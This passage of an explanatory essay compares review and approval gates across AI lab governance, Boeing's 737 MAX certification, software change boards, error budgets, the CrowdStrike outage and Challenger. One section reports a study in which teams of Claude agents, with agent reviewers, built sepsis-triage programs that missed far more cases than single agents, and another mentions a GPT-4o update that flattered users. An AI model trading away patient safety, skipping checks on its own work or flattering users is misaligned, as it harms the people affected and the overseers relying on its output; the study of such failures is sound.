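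OpenAI also reorganized the staff below the committee in 2026. In July its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also describes his successor as an executive in charge of both. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. That team assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied the report to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

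The two accounts agree that different people lead the work on different subjects, but disagree about whether a team still exists. Constantin argued that no single team now had the whole picture, but if Jain is responsible for combining the findings, Jain still has it. If Jain answers to the executive who runs research, as the July reports suggest, a single manager below the chief executive is responsible both for producing new models and for reporting what is wrong with them.

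Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision and then informed the board and the Trust. In October 2024 the company had given the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He was well placed to understand the models, but was also among the people most responsible for building them. The officer has a veto if both must agree, but is only an adviser if the chief executive's view prevails in a disagreement.

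Under version 3.2 of its policy, from April 2026, Anthropic must regularly brief the trustees, who can now also request outside review. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined them in July, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the trustees hold no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. The Trust's main power is to appoint directors, which can change a company over the years but is poorly suited to stopping an imminent release. Inside the company, the officer's judgement remained decisive for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also has a process for reviewing models before staff use them internally.

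At Google DeepMind, one or more corporate bodies must approve the response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold. A model that has reached a critical level of ability can go on general release only after the appropriate body finds its safety case adequate. This seems stronger than OpenAI's arrangement, in which the internal group only advises. But outsiders cannot tell from the framework who sits on these bodies, how they vote or which prevails if they disagree, so the executives who want the release could make up the majority.

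### What the published policies leave open

SaferAI, a French non-profit, published the most systematic comparison of these documents in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria. The median company scored 18 percent, Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, which means that much of what the policies lack is something a competitor already promises to do.

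The gap was widest in governance, where a company combining the best practices would score 75 percent and the median score was 20 percent. Most companies scored zero on having a dedicated risk executive and on internal audit, which contributed to the low median. Anthropic was the main exception on the risk executive, with 75 percent, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 percent for mentioning a related role.

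Many policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. Stelling and colleagues accept that this discretion may be practical while the science is uncertain. But it weakens anyone inside the company who wants to object. If the policy says that the company will pause, an employee can point to a breach when it doesn't, which is almost impossible if the policy only promises to consider pausing.

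They also found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific between versions without a clear justification. When a company publishes no change log, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change corrects an error or weakens a commitment. OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's policy both have change logs, but the disputes over wording described earlier show that a log does not settle whether a change was justified.

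The scores cover only what companies publish, measure whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is, and involve judgement. Anthropic scored 75 percent for having a risk executive, a post its policy describes in detail, but the score does not reflect that a co-founder has held the post. A company with a forceful reviewer whom it never mentions in public would score zero. SaferAI took its criteria partly from aviation, where formal roles and written procedures have long been normal. Aviation also provides the best evidence of what can go wrong even when these are in place.

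### Boeing employees who approved designs for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot examine every part of every new aircraft, so the law allows it to delegate. Previously, the FAA appointed individual engineers at manufacturers, who answered to the agency for the approvals they made. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization, under which it authorises a whole company, and the company chooses and manages the employees who do the work. Boeing has operated this way since 2009. About 1,500 of its employees acted as authorised representatives, making findings on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid them. The FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen staff.

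This system helped to certify the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered MCAS before crashes in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

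The committee found strong commercial pressure to avoid anything that would require extra pilot training. Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the regulator required simulator training. In the incentive model, such a contract raises the cost of an unwelcome finding. For an order of 200 aircraft, a simulator requirement would cost Boeing $200 million, not counting delays or other customers.

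A whistleblower also gave the committee an internal Boeing survey from 2016, when work on certifying the MAX was at its height. Of the representatives who responded, 39 percent had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Those who perceived pressure did not necessarily give in to it, so the survey cannot show how many approvals Boeing's representatives should have withheld. Both figures may also be too low, because people who fear consequences might hide that fear in a company survey.

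The committee did document particular failures. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew of the test result, and none of them told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to avoid describing MCAS as a new function outside the company, because calling it new could lead to more certification work and training. An authorised representative accepted this.

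Some of the failures happened inside the FAA. When its specialists wanted better protection for the cables that control the rudder, FAA managers overruled them and accepted Boeing's position. The specialists worked for a public regulator that had full legal power to refuse, and Boeing didn't pay them, but they answered to managers who had other reasons to keep the programme moving.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual representatives and assign them FAA advisers, and the company must let them speak to the agency directly. A manager who interferes with their work can face a civil penalty. The law also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees and requires the FAA to check the assumptions about human behaviour behind critical systems before delegating decisions on them.

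Later reviews found improvement but also continuing problems. In August 2021 the FAA told Boeing that about a third of a small sample of its representatives had reported problems such as pressure or obstacles to openness, close to the 39 percent of five years earlier. The questions and samples differed, so the similar figures do not prove that nothing had changed. An expert panel set up by the 2020 law issued 27 findings and 53 recommendations in February 2024. It concluded that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation by changing how it managed the representatives, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the ranking used to decide who is furloughed first. The panel also found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety culture.

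The FAA had meanwhile taken back some of the delegated work. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the certificates that declare each new 737 MAX fit to fly, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it restored part of that authority, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. This could also serve as an experiment. Both groups inspect aircraft from the same production line, so if Boeing's inspectors find far fewer faults per aircraft than the FAA's, the difference is probably in the inspectors.

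### What independence consists of

Boeing's representatives had the formal power to withhold an approval, but they lacked the rest of the organisation's support for using it.

A separate reporting line is the most visible part of that support. All internal lines eventually meet, usually at the chief executive, so the level at which they meet matters. If the reviewer and the project leader share a manager who has promised a launch date, that manager can settle a disagreement before anyone more senior hears of it. Before the space shuttle Challenger launched in 1986, managers overruled engineers at their own company who had objected. OpenAI's merger of research and safety appears to have lowered the meeting point by one level, at least for disputes that the head of safety cannot settle.

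Pay and promotion can compromise reviewers' independence even when the organisation chart protects it, as the 2024 panel found at Boeing. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can reappoint them. OpenAI says the turnover brings in fresh perspectives, but a member who has objected to several launches can be reappointed only by the people who wanted those launches. Employees at AI companies also receive much of their pay in shares. Suppose a reviewer owns shares worth 2 million dollars and expects that refusing to approve a launch would lower the price by 5 percent. Refusing would cost that reviewer 100,000 dollars, even if no manager mentions it. Anthropic's trustees avoid this conflict because they own no shares in the company, though they are further from the work.

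A reviewer also needs information that the project team has not selected. The FAA could not weigh a simulator result that nobody had shown it. OpenAI's agreement with Delaware entitles the committee's chair to everything that the directors of the business regularly receive, and to any additional safety information they get. This helps, but the directors themselves depend on what managers send them. Expertise helps a committee ask for what is missing, such as test results that an outsider might not know to request. The OpenAI Foundation has appointed Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and later evaluated advanced models for the US government, to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. Employees lower down have a more limited right to ask OpenAI for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation.

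Whether people pass on what they know depends on how well dissent is protected. In February 2026, Anthropic expanded its channels for reporting breaches and added a way to ask informally about possible ones. Its policy also forbids retaliation. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about possible violations of its framework or about how the company applies it. California's Senate Bill 53 adds legal protection for employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. These protections are easiest to apply when someone has broken a rule. They help less when an employee thinks a decision is wrong even though everyone followed the procedure, as in most disagreements over a safety case. A manager can also punish that employee in ways that are not visibly retaliation, such as leaving them out of the next review.

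The last component is the power to stop work, which the foundation's committee has and OpenAI's advisory group lacks. A right to early notice may matter almost as much as this power. If a committee hears about a model a month before launch, it can ask for more tests with little disruption. If it hears the evening before, when customers and journalists already have a date, it has to choose between embarrassing the company publicly and allowing a release it has not properly examined.

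### What distance costs

Moving the decision away from the team has drawbacks, as the MAX case also shows. The FAA was more independent than Boeing but understood MCAS less well, partly because Boeing withheld information and partly because the agency had delegated so much of the work that it had fewer chances to learn. The adviser on the Nimrod safety case was independent of the manufacturer but signed off without having read its reports.

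Suppose an engineer on the team recognises 80 percent of serious faults but, under pressure, reports only half of those. The company then learns of 40 percent of the faults. A reviewer from outside the team who recognises 40 percent and reports 95 percent of those would report 38 percent of the faults, so replacing the engineer with the reviewer gains nothing. But if protection against retaliation leads the engineer to report 90 percent of what they recognise, the company learns of 72 percent. With these numbers, protecting the engineer works better than replacing them. The result reverses if the pressure is so strong that no protection works, or if the engineer has come to believe that the faults are harmless.

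A separate reviewer can also make the team careless. Suppose a team working alone would find 80 of 100 faults. Knowing that a reviewer will check its work, the team looks less hard and finds 60, and the reviewer finds half of the remaining 40. The total is still 80, so the company has paid for a reviewer without catching more faults. If the team keeps up its effort, the same reviewer raises the total to 90. Managers can discourage the slack by counting every fault that reaches the reviewer against the team, but this also gives the team a reason to hide faults from the reviewer.

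These drawbacks are the best argument for what OpenAI did in 2026. Specialists in biology or cybersecurity who work alongside researchers may learn of a dangerous ability months before a separate team would, while the model is still easy to change. They may also persuade colleagues who would ignore a memo from another department. But the executive who controls the launch schedule doesn't also have to control the specialists' careers. A company can seat them beside its researchers and let someone outside research decide their pay. Boeing's representatives also worked close to the design, and several of them knew about the slow reaction in the simulator, but that knowledge did not reach the FAA.

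## Approvals, code review and release freezes in software

Some software teams release changes several times a day, while an aircraft maker certifies a new design once every few years. Software companies therefore have far more data on whether an approver outside the team stops more faults than a colleague within it.

### From the author to production

Suppose a developer at an online shop rewrites the code that retries failed card payments and uploads the change. A server then runs automated tests on it. A failed test should block the change until someone finds the cause. But the developer can usually rerun the test, which will eventually pass if its result varies by chance, or disable it as unreliable.

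In code review, a colleague reads a change and either approves it or asks for corrections. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) describe three ways a reviewer is chosen in the review tool Gerrit: the change's author invites someone, the tool assigns someone with relevant expertise, or someone volunteers. An author who invites the reviewer can pick a friend who approves everything, and some projects let authors approve their own changes. A team can set Gerrit to require a positive score from at least one reviewer and one tester, though the tester may be a program.

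Some companies then require a manager or a committee to approve the release. The author may be able to avoid this by labelling the change as routine or as an emergency. In a staged rollout, the new version reaches perhaps 1 percent of customers first, then 10 percent, then everyone, as long as error rates stay normal. An author who controls the rollout can skip a stage. If something goes wrong, the team rolls back, which restores the previous version. Rollback reduces the harm from a wrong approval but doesn't undo everything, such as duplicate charges to customers.

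All these shortcuts have legitimate uses. Some tests are unreliable, and if the shop goes down at three in the morning, a developer may have to fix it before a reviewer is available.

### Approval by an outside board

Many companies give the decision to someone outside the team through a change advisory board, a committee that must approve significant changes before they go live. DORA, a research group that is now part of Google Cloud, tested whether such boards help in its *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019). Respondents whose organisations required approval from a board or a senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest of four performance groups. DORA found no evidence that they had fewer failed changes, meaning changes that degrade the service and need a repair or a rollback. It did find support for the idea that approvals might backfire by slowing releases, which leads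 teams to save up their changes and release larger batches, in which more can go wrong at once.

Almost 1,000 people answered the survey that year. DORA recruited them through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so the sample probably consists of people already interested in its methods. Respondents described their approval process and their results at the same time, and DORA fitted a model based on correlations between the answers. Such a model can show that boards and poor performance occur together, but not that boards cause poor performance. A company with frequent outages may set up a board in response, and DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after failed releases.

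The 2.6 figure is also partly a result of DORA's definition of performance, which combines speed with stability. A board that takes two weeks to meet slows a team down whether or not it catches any problems. The figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because only 12 percent of respondents were low performers. If half of all respondents had a board, about 17 percent of those with one would be low performers, compared with about 7 percent of those without.

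The finding on failed changes matters more because a board exists to prevent them. Respondents chose their failure rate from six ranges, the lowest being 0 to 15 percent. The typical team in each of the top three groups was in that range, so a board that cut failures from 12 percent to 6 would usually have left the answer unchanged. The rate also counts a brief glitch the same as a severe outage, so it could miss the benefit of a board that prevents only the worst failures. And if failure-prone companies are more likely to have boards, comparing companies with and without them could hide a real benefit.

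Even so, this is the best evidence against simply adding distant approvers. Supporters of approval boards predicted that they would make systems more stable, but DORA's researchers repeatedly failed to find this effect. They had already reported in the 2018 book *Accelerate*, as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, that outside approval correlated with slower delivery but not with the failure rate. They concluded that it was worse than having no approval process at all, but correlations alone can't establish that.

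The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, studied nearly a million technology changes from 2019. Change boards approved over 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed, and some firms' boards had not rejected a single change that year, as HSF Kramer (2021) reports. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*, the regulator thought that boards might act more as "flight control" than as a check on quality. That is, they may mainly stop changes from colliding. Most firms told the regulator that they were confident in their ability to assess risk, but Osborne Clarke's *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021) suggests that they were overconfident, because the wider findings did not support them.

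Pinsent Masons' *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* gives incident rates of 3.8 percent for major changes, 1.6 percent for all changes and 1.5 percent for emergency changes. The review boards may still have helped, since major changes are harder and might have failed more often without them. The low rate for emergency changes is more surprising, because people make them in a hurry. The regulator suggested that firms were more alert to the risk of emergency changes, but many of these changes may also be small.

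Companies still have reason to control changes. The regulator found that firms had more successful changes when their arrangements for managing them had been in place for at least a year. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that effective change management was associated with more reliable services, but that sending every change to a board was associated with no improvement. A board that has to review every change has little time for the few that need its attention.

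DORA recommends that a colleague approve each change during development, with automated tests to catch what the colleague misses. It keeps the rule that nobody may approve their own work, and would have boards focus on coordination and major business decisions. One reason is that people far from a change may not understand its consequences. The advice suits changes that a team can quickly reverse, and in all but the lowest group the typical team restored service within a day. It is less persuasive for a release that could do irreversible harm, because a board that stops one disaster in several years could then be worth a lot of delay.

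### What a colleague's approval is worth

If peer review is to replace the approval board, it matters whether reviewers catch faults. McIntosh and colleagues studied four releases of three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. They tested whether review coverage and participation were related to the number of defects that users and developers found after release, allowing for other influences such as component size. Coverage is the share of changes that anyone reviewed, and participation is how much reviewers engaged with a change. Components with low coverage had up to two additional defects, and those with low participation had up to five. Coverage made a significant difference in only two of the four releases. The larger effect of participation fits the idea that an approval without discussion is worth little.

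In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis on the Qt data with the same methods and could not confirm the earlier finding. Many of the measures are correlated, so an analyst has to leave some out, and the apparent effect of review depended heavily on which ones were omitted. Models without any review measures fitted the data as well or better. The researchers discussed this with McIntosh, who thought review measures were unlikely to explain more than traditional ones, such as a component's earlier defects.

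Krutauz and colleagues also studied Google's Chrome browser, and their study is some of the best evidence on hasty approval at a large company. Paid Google developers write most of Chrome, and every change needs a review. The study counted a review as rushed if it went faster than 200 lines of code an hour. A colleague who approves a 500-line change after ten minutes is going 15 times faster than that. The study also counted changes that only the author had approved and changes that nobody had discussed. None of these measures had a direct link to later defects. Undiscussed changes tended to be in files that had already had many defects, and such files went on to have more.

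This doesn't show that hasty approval is harmless. Reviewers can safely approve simple changes quickly, and such changes have few defects, so the harm from careless haste may be hidden among many sensible quick approvals. Counting defects after release also leaves out those that reviewers caught earlier. A company could measure more directly how well reviewers catch defects by putting known faults into changes and counting how many they notice. Until it does, it cannot infer much from the fact that somebody approved every change.

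### Error budgets

Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, have developed a gate that depends less on anyone's judgement. They agree on a target for how much of the time the service must work, and the remaining time is the error budget. With a target of 99.9 percent, a service may fail 0.1 percent of the time, or about 43 minutes in 30 days. Developers can release what they like until the budget is used up, and then releases stop.

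*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) is Google's template for an invented game service. It counts failed requests instead of minutes of downtime, and a million requests in four weeks give a budget of 1,000 errors. If the service exceeds its budget, the team halts all changes except fixes for security problems and the most urgent bugs until the service is back within its target. Any incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget requires a written investigation. Halting changes makes sense because, according to Thurgood, changes cause roughly 70 percent of outages.

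Routine errors usually use up part of the budget. In the worked scenarios in *Applying the Escalation Policy*, Tipton and Bramley (2018) assume that they use up half. That would leave about 22 minutes in a 30-day month, so one bad release that takes half an hour to roll back would be enough to trigger a freeze.

A rule of this kind is hard to argue with because the team accepted it before anyone knew which release it would stop. Software counts the errors, so nobody has to tell a colleague that the work isn't good enough. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* says error budgets remove the built-in tension between the engineers who run a service and the developers who want to change it. In the incentive model, the budget also raises *H*, how much a failure hurts the team itself, because a careless release today can prevent the team from releasing anything next week.

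A company can still get round the rule by loosening the target. At 99.5 percent, the monthly budget is 216 minutes, so a 100-minute outage that used more than twice the old budget would use less than half of the new one. A company may have good reason to choose 99.5 percent if its customers don't mind, but it should not make that choice during a freeze.

The length of a release freeze also depends on the budget period. Google describes budgets that reset each month, so a team that overspends on the 29th may be free to release again within days. Under the rolling four-week window in Thurgood's template, a large outage can block releases for 28 days.

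Teams can also use exceptions to avoid a freeze. A developer can describe a new feature as a security fix, or argue that certain errors should not count because they affected no users. Under Thurgood's template, the chief technology officer settles disputes over the calculation, but he or she may want the release as much as the team does. Google Cloud (2018) describes a freeze as the standard response to a series of bad releases but also as a last resort, so managers will probably look for alternatives first.

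An error budget also covers only the failures that the software counts. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, but ChatGPT was still answering them, so the update would not have used up any of an availability budget. Because the rule reacts only to failures that have already happened, it also cannot protect against a failure that must never happen.

### The update that crashed millions of computers

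On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed millions of Windows computers (The Hacker News, 2024). The company withdrew it after 78 minutes. The update had passed an automatic check that should have caught the fault.

CrowdStrike's customers run a program called a sensor that watches for attacks. The company occasionally releases new code for the sensor, and much more often sends it new patterns to look for. In February 2024 it introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed the mismatch because the test patterns had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. A stress test in March passed for the same reason, and so did four patterns that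 CrowdStrike sent to customers that spring.

One of the patterns in the July update required a specific value in the 21st field, but the sensor's code mistakenly supplied only 20 values. The automatic check, called the Content Validator, approved the pattern because it compared it with the written definition of its type, which correctly listed 21 fields, and not with the sensor's code. When sensors tried to read the missing value, they read memory beyond the end of the list and Windows crashed. Running the pattern on one real sensor would probably have exposed the fault.

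According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update because of the March test, its trust in the validator and the earlier successes. But the earlier patterns had all avoided the faulty field, so the four successes provided no information about it, and more successes of that kind would not have either.

CrowdStrike already had a stricter gate for new sensor code. It tried the code on its own computers, then on those of early adopters, before offering it to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Patterns skipped these stages because CrowdStrike classed them as configuration data, not code, even though they could also crash a computer. Thurgood's template avoids this gap by treating data changes as releases.

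A staged rollout would have greatly reduced the damage, though it would not have removed the fault. If the update was meant for 10 million computers, a first stage of 1 percent would have reached 100,000. The sensor failed the next time Windows sent it a certain kind of routine notification, so many of those computers would have crashed quickly, and CrowdStrike could have stopped before updating the other 9.9 million. This works only if somebody notices the crashes, and a crashed computer sends no error report, so the monitoring system must count computers that stop reporting as failures.

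Staging leaves computers in the later stages unprotected against a new attack for longer, and it catches only faults that appear while the team is watching. CrowdStrike has since added stages for patterns, with a waiting period after each, and lets customers decide when and where to install them. It also corrected the validator and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it.

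### Code that AI writes and AI reviews

AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, now write complete changes and submit them as pull requests, the usual way to propose a change to a project. This gives reviewers more to read. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. The number of changes probably matters more than this modest increase per change, because a project that receives twice as many changes has at least twice the reviewing to do.

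In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found no recorded review for 61 percent. Of the pull requests that were reviewed, 59 percent were reviewed only by AI, so a person took part in reviewing about 16 percent of the total.

The contrast with human-written changes is smaller than this suggests. Duma and colleagues also compared the two kinds of change within the same projects, and their counts imply that a person helped review 30 percent of the agents' pull requests and 31 percent of those by people. But 26 percent of people's comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failed test, compared with under 2 percent on pull requests by people. Someone telling an agent what to do next may not be judging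 whether the whole change is sound.

Human review of agents' code has become more common. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of agents' merged pull requests (changes accepted into the project) without any human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent by early 2026, the same share as for human-written ones. But in 40.1 percent of cases, the only person who examined an agent's change was the developer who had asked for it, compared with 21.5 percent for human-written changes. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code therefore depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer. When judging a gate, it is safer not to count them, because a developer who asked for a change usually wants it merged.

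Agarwal and colleagues contrast the trend they report with another team's finding that individual reviewers approve more and comment less as they get used to agents. Both can be true if reviewers look at more changes but review each one less thoroughly.

The evidence on defects is also ambiguous. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Rahman and Shihab that developers modify agents' code less often than human code, but a larger share of the modifications are corrections. If 100 human changes led to 40 later modifications and 100 agent changes led to 30, with 12 corrections in each group, the share of corrections would be 30 percent for humans and 40 percent for agents, even though the number of corrections was the same.

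### Teams of agents that check less

If people can't keep up with reviewing agents' work, companies may let agents review one another's. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested how well this protects safety, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. They compared a single agent with a team in which one agent managed eight others that wrote code, all running on the same model.

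In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the cost limit allowed treatment for only 14, so even perfect choices would have missed half the cases. Catching 95 percent would have cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

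Programs from teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than programs from single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and only 1 to 5 points for the two weaker models. The gaps were smaller on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, and Mythos Preview had the smallest.

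Review by other agents did not reliably help. The researchers tried giving each coder its own reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. Reviewers could send work back until they were satisfied, but review made little difference even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either.

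The most effective approach was to name one of the eight coders as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write a safety document for the whole team. The table shows the average improvement in the safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points, with the single agent for comparison. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and, in the second, the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

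| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead alone made almost no difference in the news task, so a company should not rely only on appointing one. Srinivasan and colleagues think the lead and the document work differently. The document seems to make agents more cautious in their own part of the work, while the lead gives one agent a reason to try out the finished program.

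Their records support this for the sepsis task. Agents in ordinary teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to repair it when they noticed. These three behaviours statistically account for 84 percent of the gap between teams and single agents, but the researchers did not control the behaviours directly, so the figure does not prove that they caused the gap. In the news task, the same behaviours accounted for little of the gap.

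A program that treats every patient catches every case at $4,000 each, so a higher safety score is not always better. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore used the single agent's choice as their target instead of the highest possible score. They used a Claude model to classify the agents' behaviour, and other companies' models may act differently.

The safety lead belonged to the team and shared its cost target, so the team was still clearing its own gate. The lead helped with the sepsis program because checking the finished product was now somebody's job. Unlike an agent, a human safety lead has a salary and career at stake, and so would also need the kind of protection that Boeing's representatives lacked.

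## Waivers and routine that wear a gate down

A gate can weaken even if nobody rewrites the standard or replaces the person who signs. Sometimes exceptions become so common that people expect them, as when developers use an emergency bypass for ordinary changes. In other cases, people keep recording a check after they have stopped doing it properly. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is the best-known example of the first problem, and some of the best measurements of the second come from surgical safety checklists.

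### How damaged seals became acceptable

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each joint between booster segments had two rubber seals called O-rings, the second as a backup for the first. Morton Thiokol made the boosters and answered to NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither organisation had expected hot gas to touch the rings, and when it did, they raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

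NASA first made an exception for the joint before most of the damage occurred. Tests had shown that the joint opened slightly under pressure, so the second ring might not seal if the first failed. In December 1982 Marshall stopped classifying the joint as having a backup. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so in March 1983, less than a week before the next flight, a senior official signed a waiver. Two managers told the commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official denied this. Many of those involved still believed the second ring would nearly always work.

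| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas ate 0.053 inches into a first ring | Nobody raised it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion of first rings in two joints | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a test ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985, at 53°F | Soot passed first rings in both boosters, and heat reached a second ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
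| April 1985 | A first ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the second ring eroded too | Marshall imposed a launch constraint |

The margin in the second row was only about 5 percent, and the erosion in April 1985 was nearly twice the supposed maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, that this cast doubt on the analysis of the other joints as well. Mulloy said that a leak check at too low a pressure had missed a ring that could not seal. Marshall therefore raised the pressure for nozzle joints, as it already had for the joints between segments. But the check blew holes in the protective putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. As Marshall raised the nozzle check pressure in two steps, the share of flights with nozzle damage went from 12 to 56 and then to 88 percent.

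A launch constraint was supposed to stop flights until engineers had fixed the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur. Mulloy imposed the constraint in July 1985 and then waived it for six flights in a row. The commission found that the two highest levels of shuttle management did not know about the constraint or the waivers. In December, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, although nobody had solved it. An engineer who had recommended closing it told the commission he did so "because I was asked to do it". Mulloy said he rejected the request, but staff mistakenly recorded the problem as closed five days before Challenger's launch. As a result, there was no open constraint to consider at the last readiness review.

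### The call on the eve of launch

On 27 January forecasters predicted about 26°F for the next morning's launch, far below the 53°F of the coldest previous flight. Thiokol's engineers explained on a conference call that cold rubber is stiffer and takes longer to seal, and the company recommended waiting until the rings were at 53°F or warmer. Mulloy rejected the reasoning. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. According to the commission, nobody had thought to invite a safety representative.

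Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Two of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior executive then asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching. Mulloy and his superior did not tell the officials responsible for the launch about the dispute.

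Lund later testified that the usual burden of proof had been reversed that evening. Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready, but this time, he said, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Thiokol could not prove that with the data available. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger, and a prediction that every joint would fail would have been wrong, since five held the next morning. A team that may proceed whenever nobody can prove danger will tend to proceed in the conditions it understands least.

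The engineers had stronger evidence than they presented. The people on the call compared only the flights with damage, whose temperatures ranged from 53 to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. The commission included the flights without damage and found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be less than half of 1 percent. That slightly overstates the case, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data, and its count covers the joints between segments but not the nozzle joints. Still, the comparison would have given the engineers the numbers NASA was asking for.

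### Mistake or choice

The sociologist Diane Vaughan summarises her long study of these decisions in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) and calls what happened the normalisation of deviance. Engineers and managers first treated each new kind of damage as an increased risk, then analysed it and reclassified it as normal. Each step looked reasonable compared with the one before, so they came to accept damage that would have alarmed them if it had appeared all at once.

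Vaughan gives three reasons why this lasted. The group working on the boosters developed a shared belief that the risk was acceptable, and intermittent damage with seemingly separate causes did little to change it. NASA's wider culture valued numbers, schedules and correct procedure, so people who followed every rule felt sure of the result. Senior managers knew mainly what the group told them, because they had to oversee a machine with 60 million parts. Vaughan concludes that the disaster was a mistake rather than misconduct, and that managers broke no rules.

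The commission's account differs on that last point. It found that launch constraints were supposed to go to higher management and that this one did not. It also concluded that Thiokol reversed itself to accommodate a major customer. *O-rings and production pressure* (2019) develops this argument from a memoir by Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, who refused to sign the recommendation to launch. NASA was considering a second supplier and had delayed signing a large contract, which together could have cost Thiokol more than a billion dollars. In the incentive model, *D* was very large for the company, though not for the engineers.

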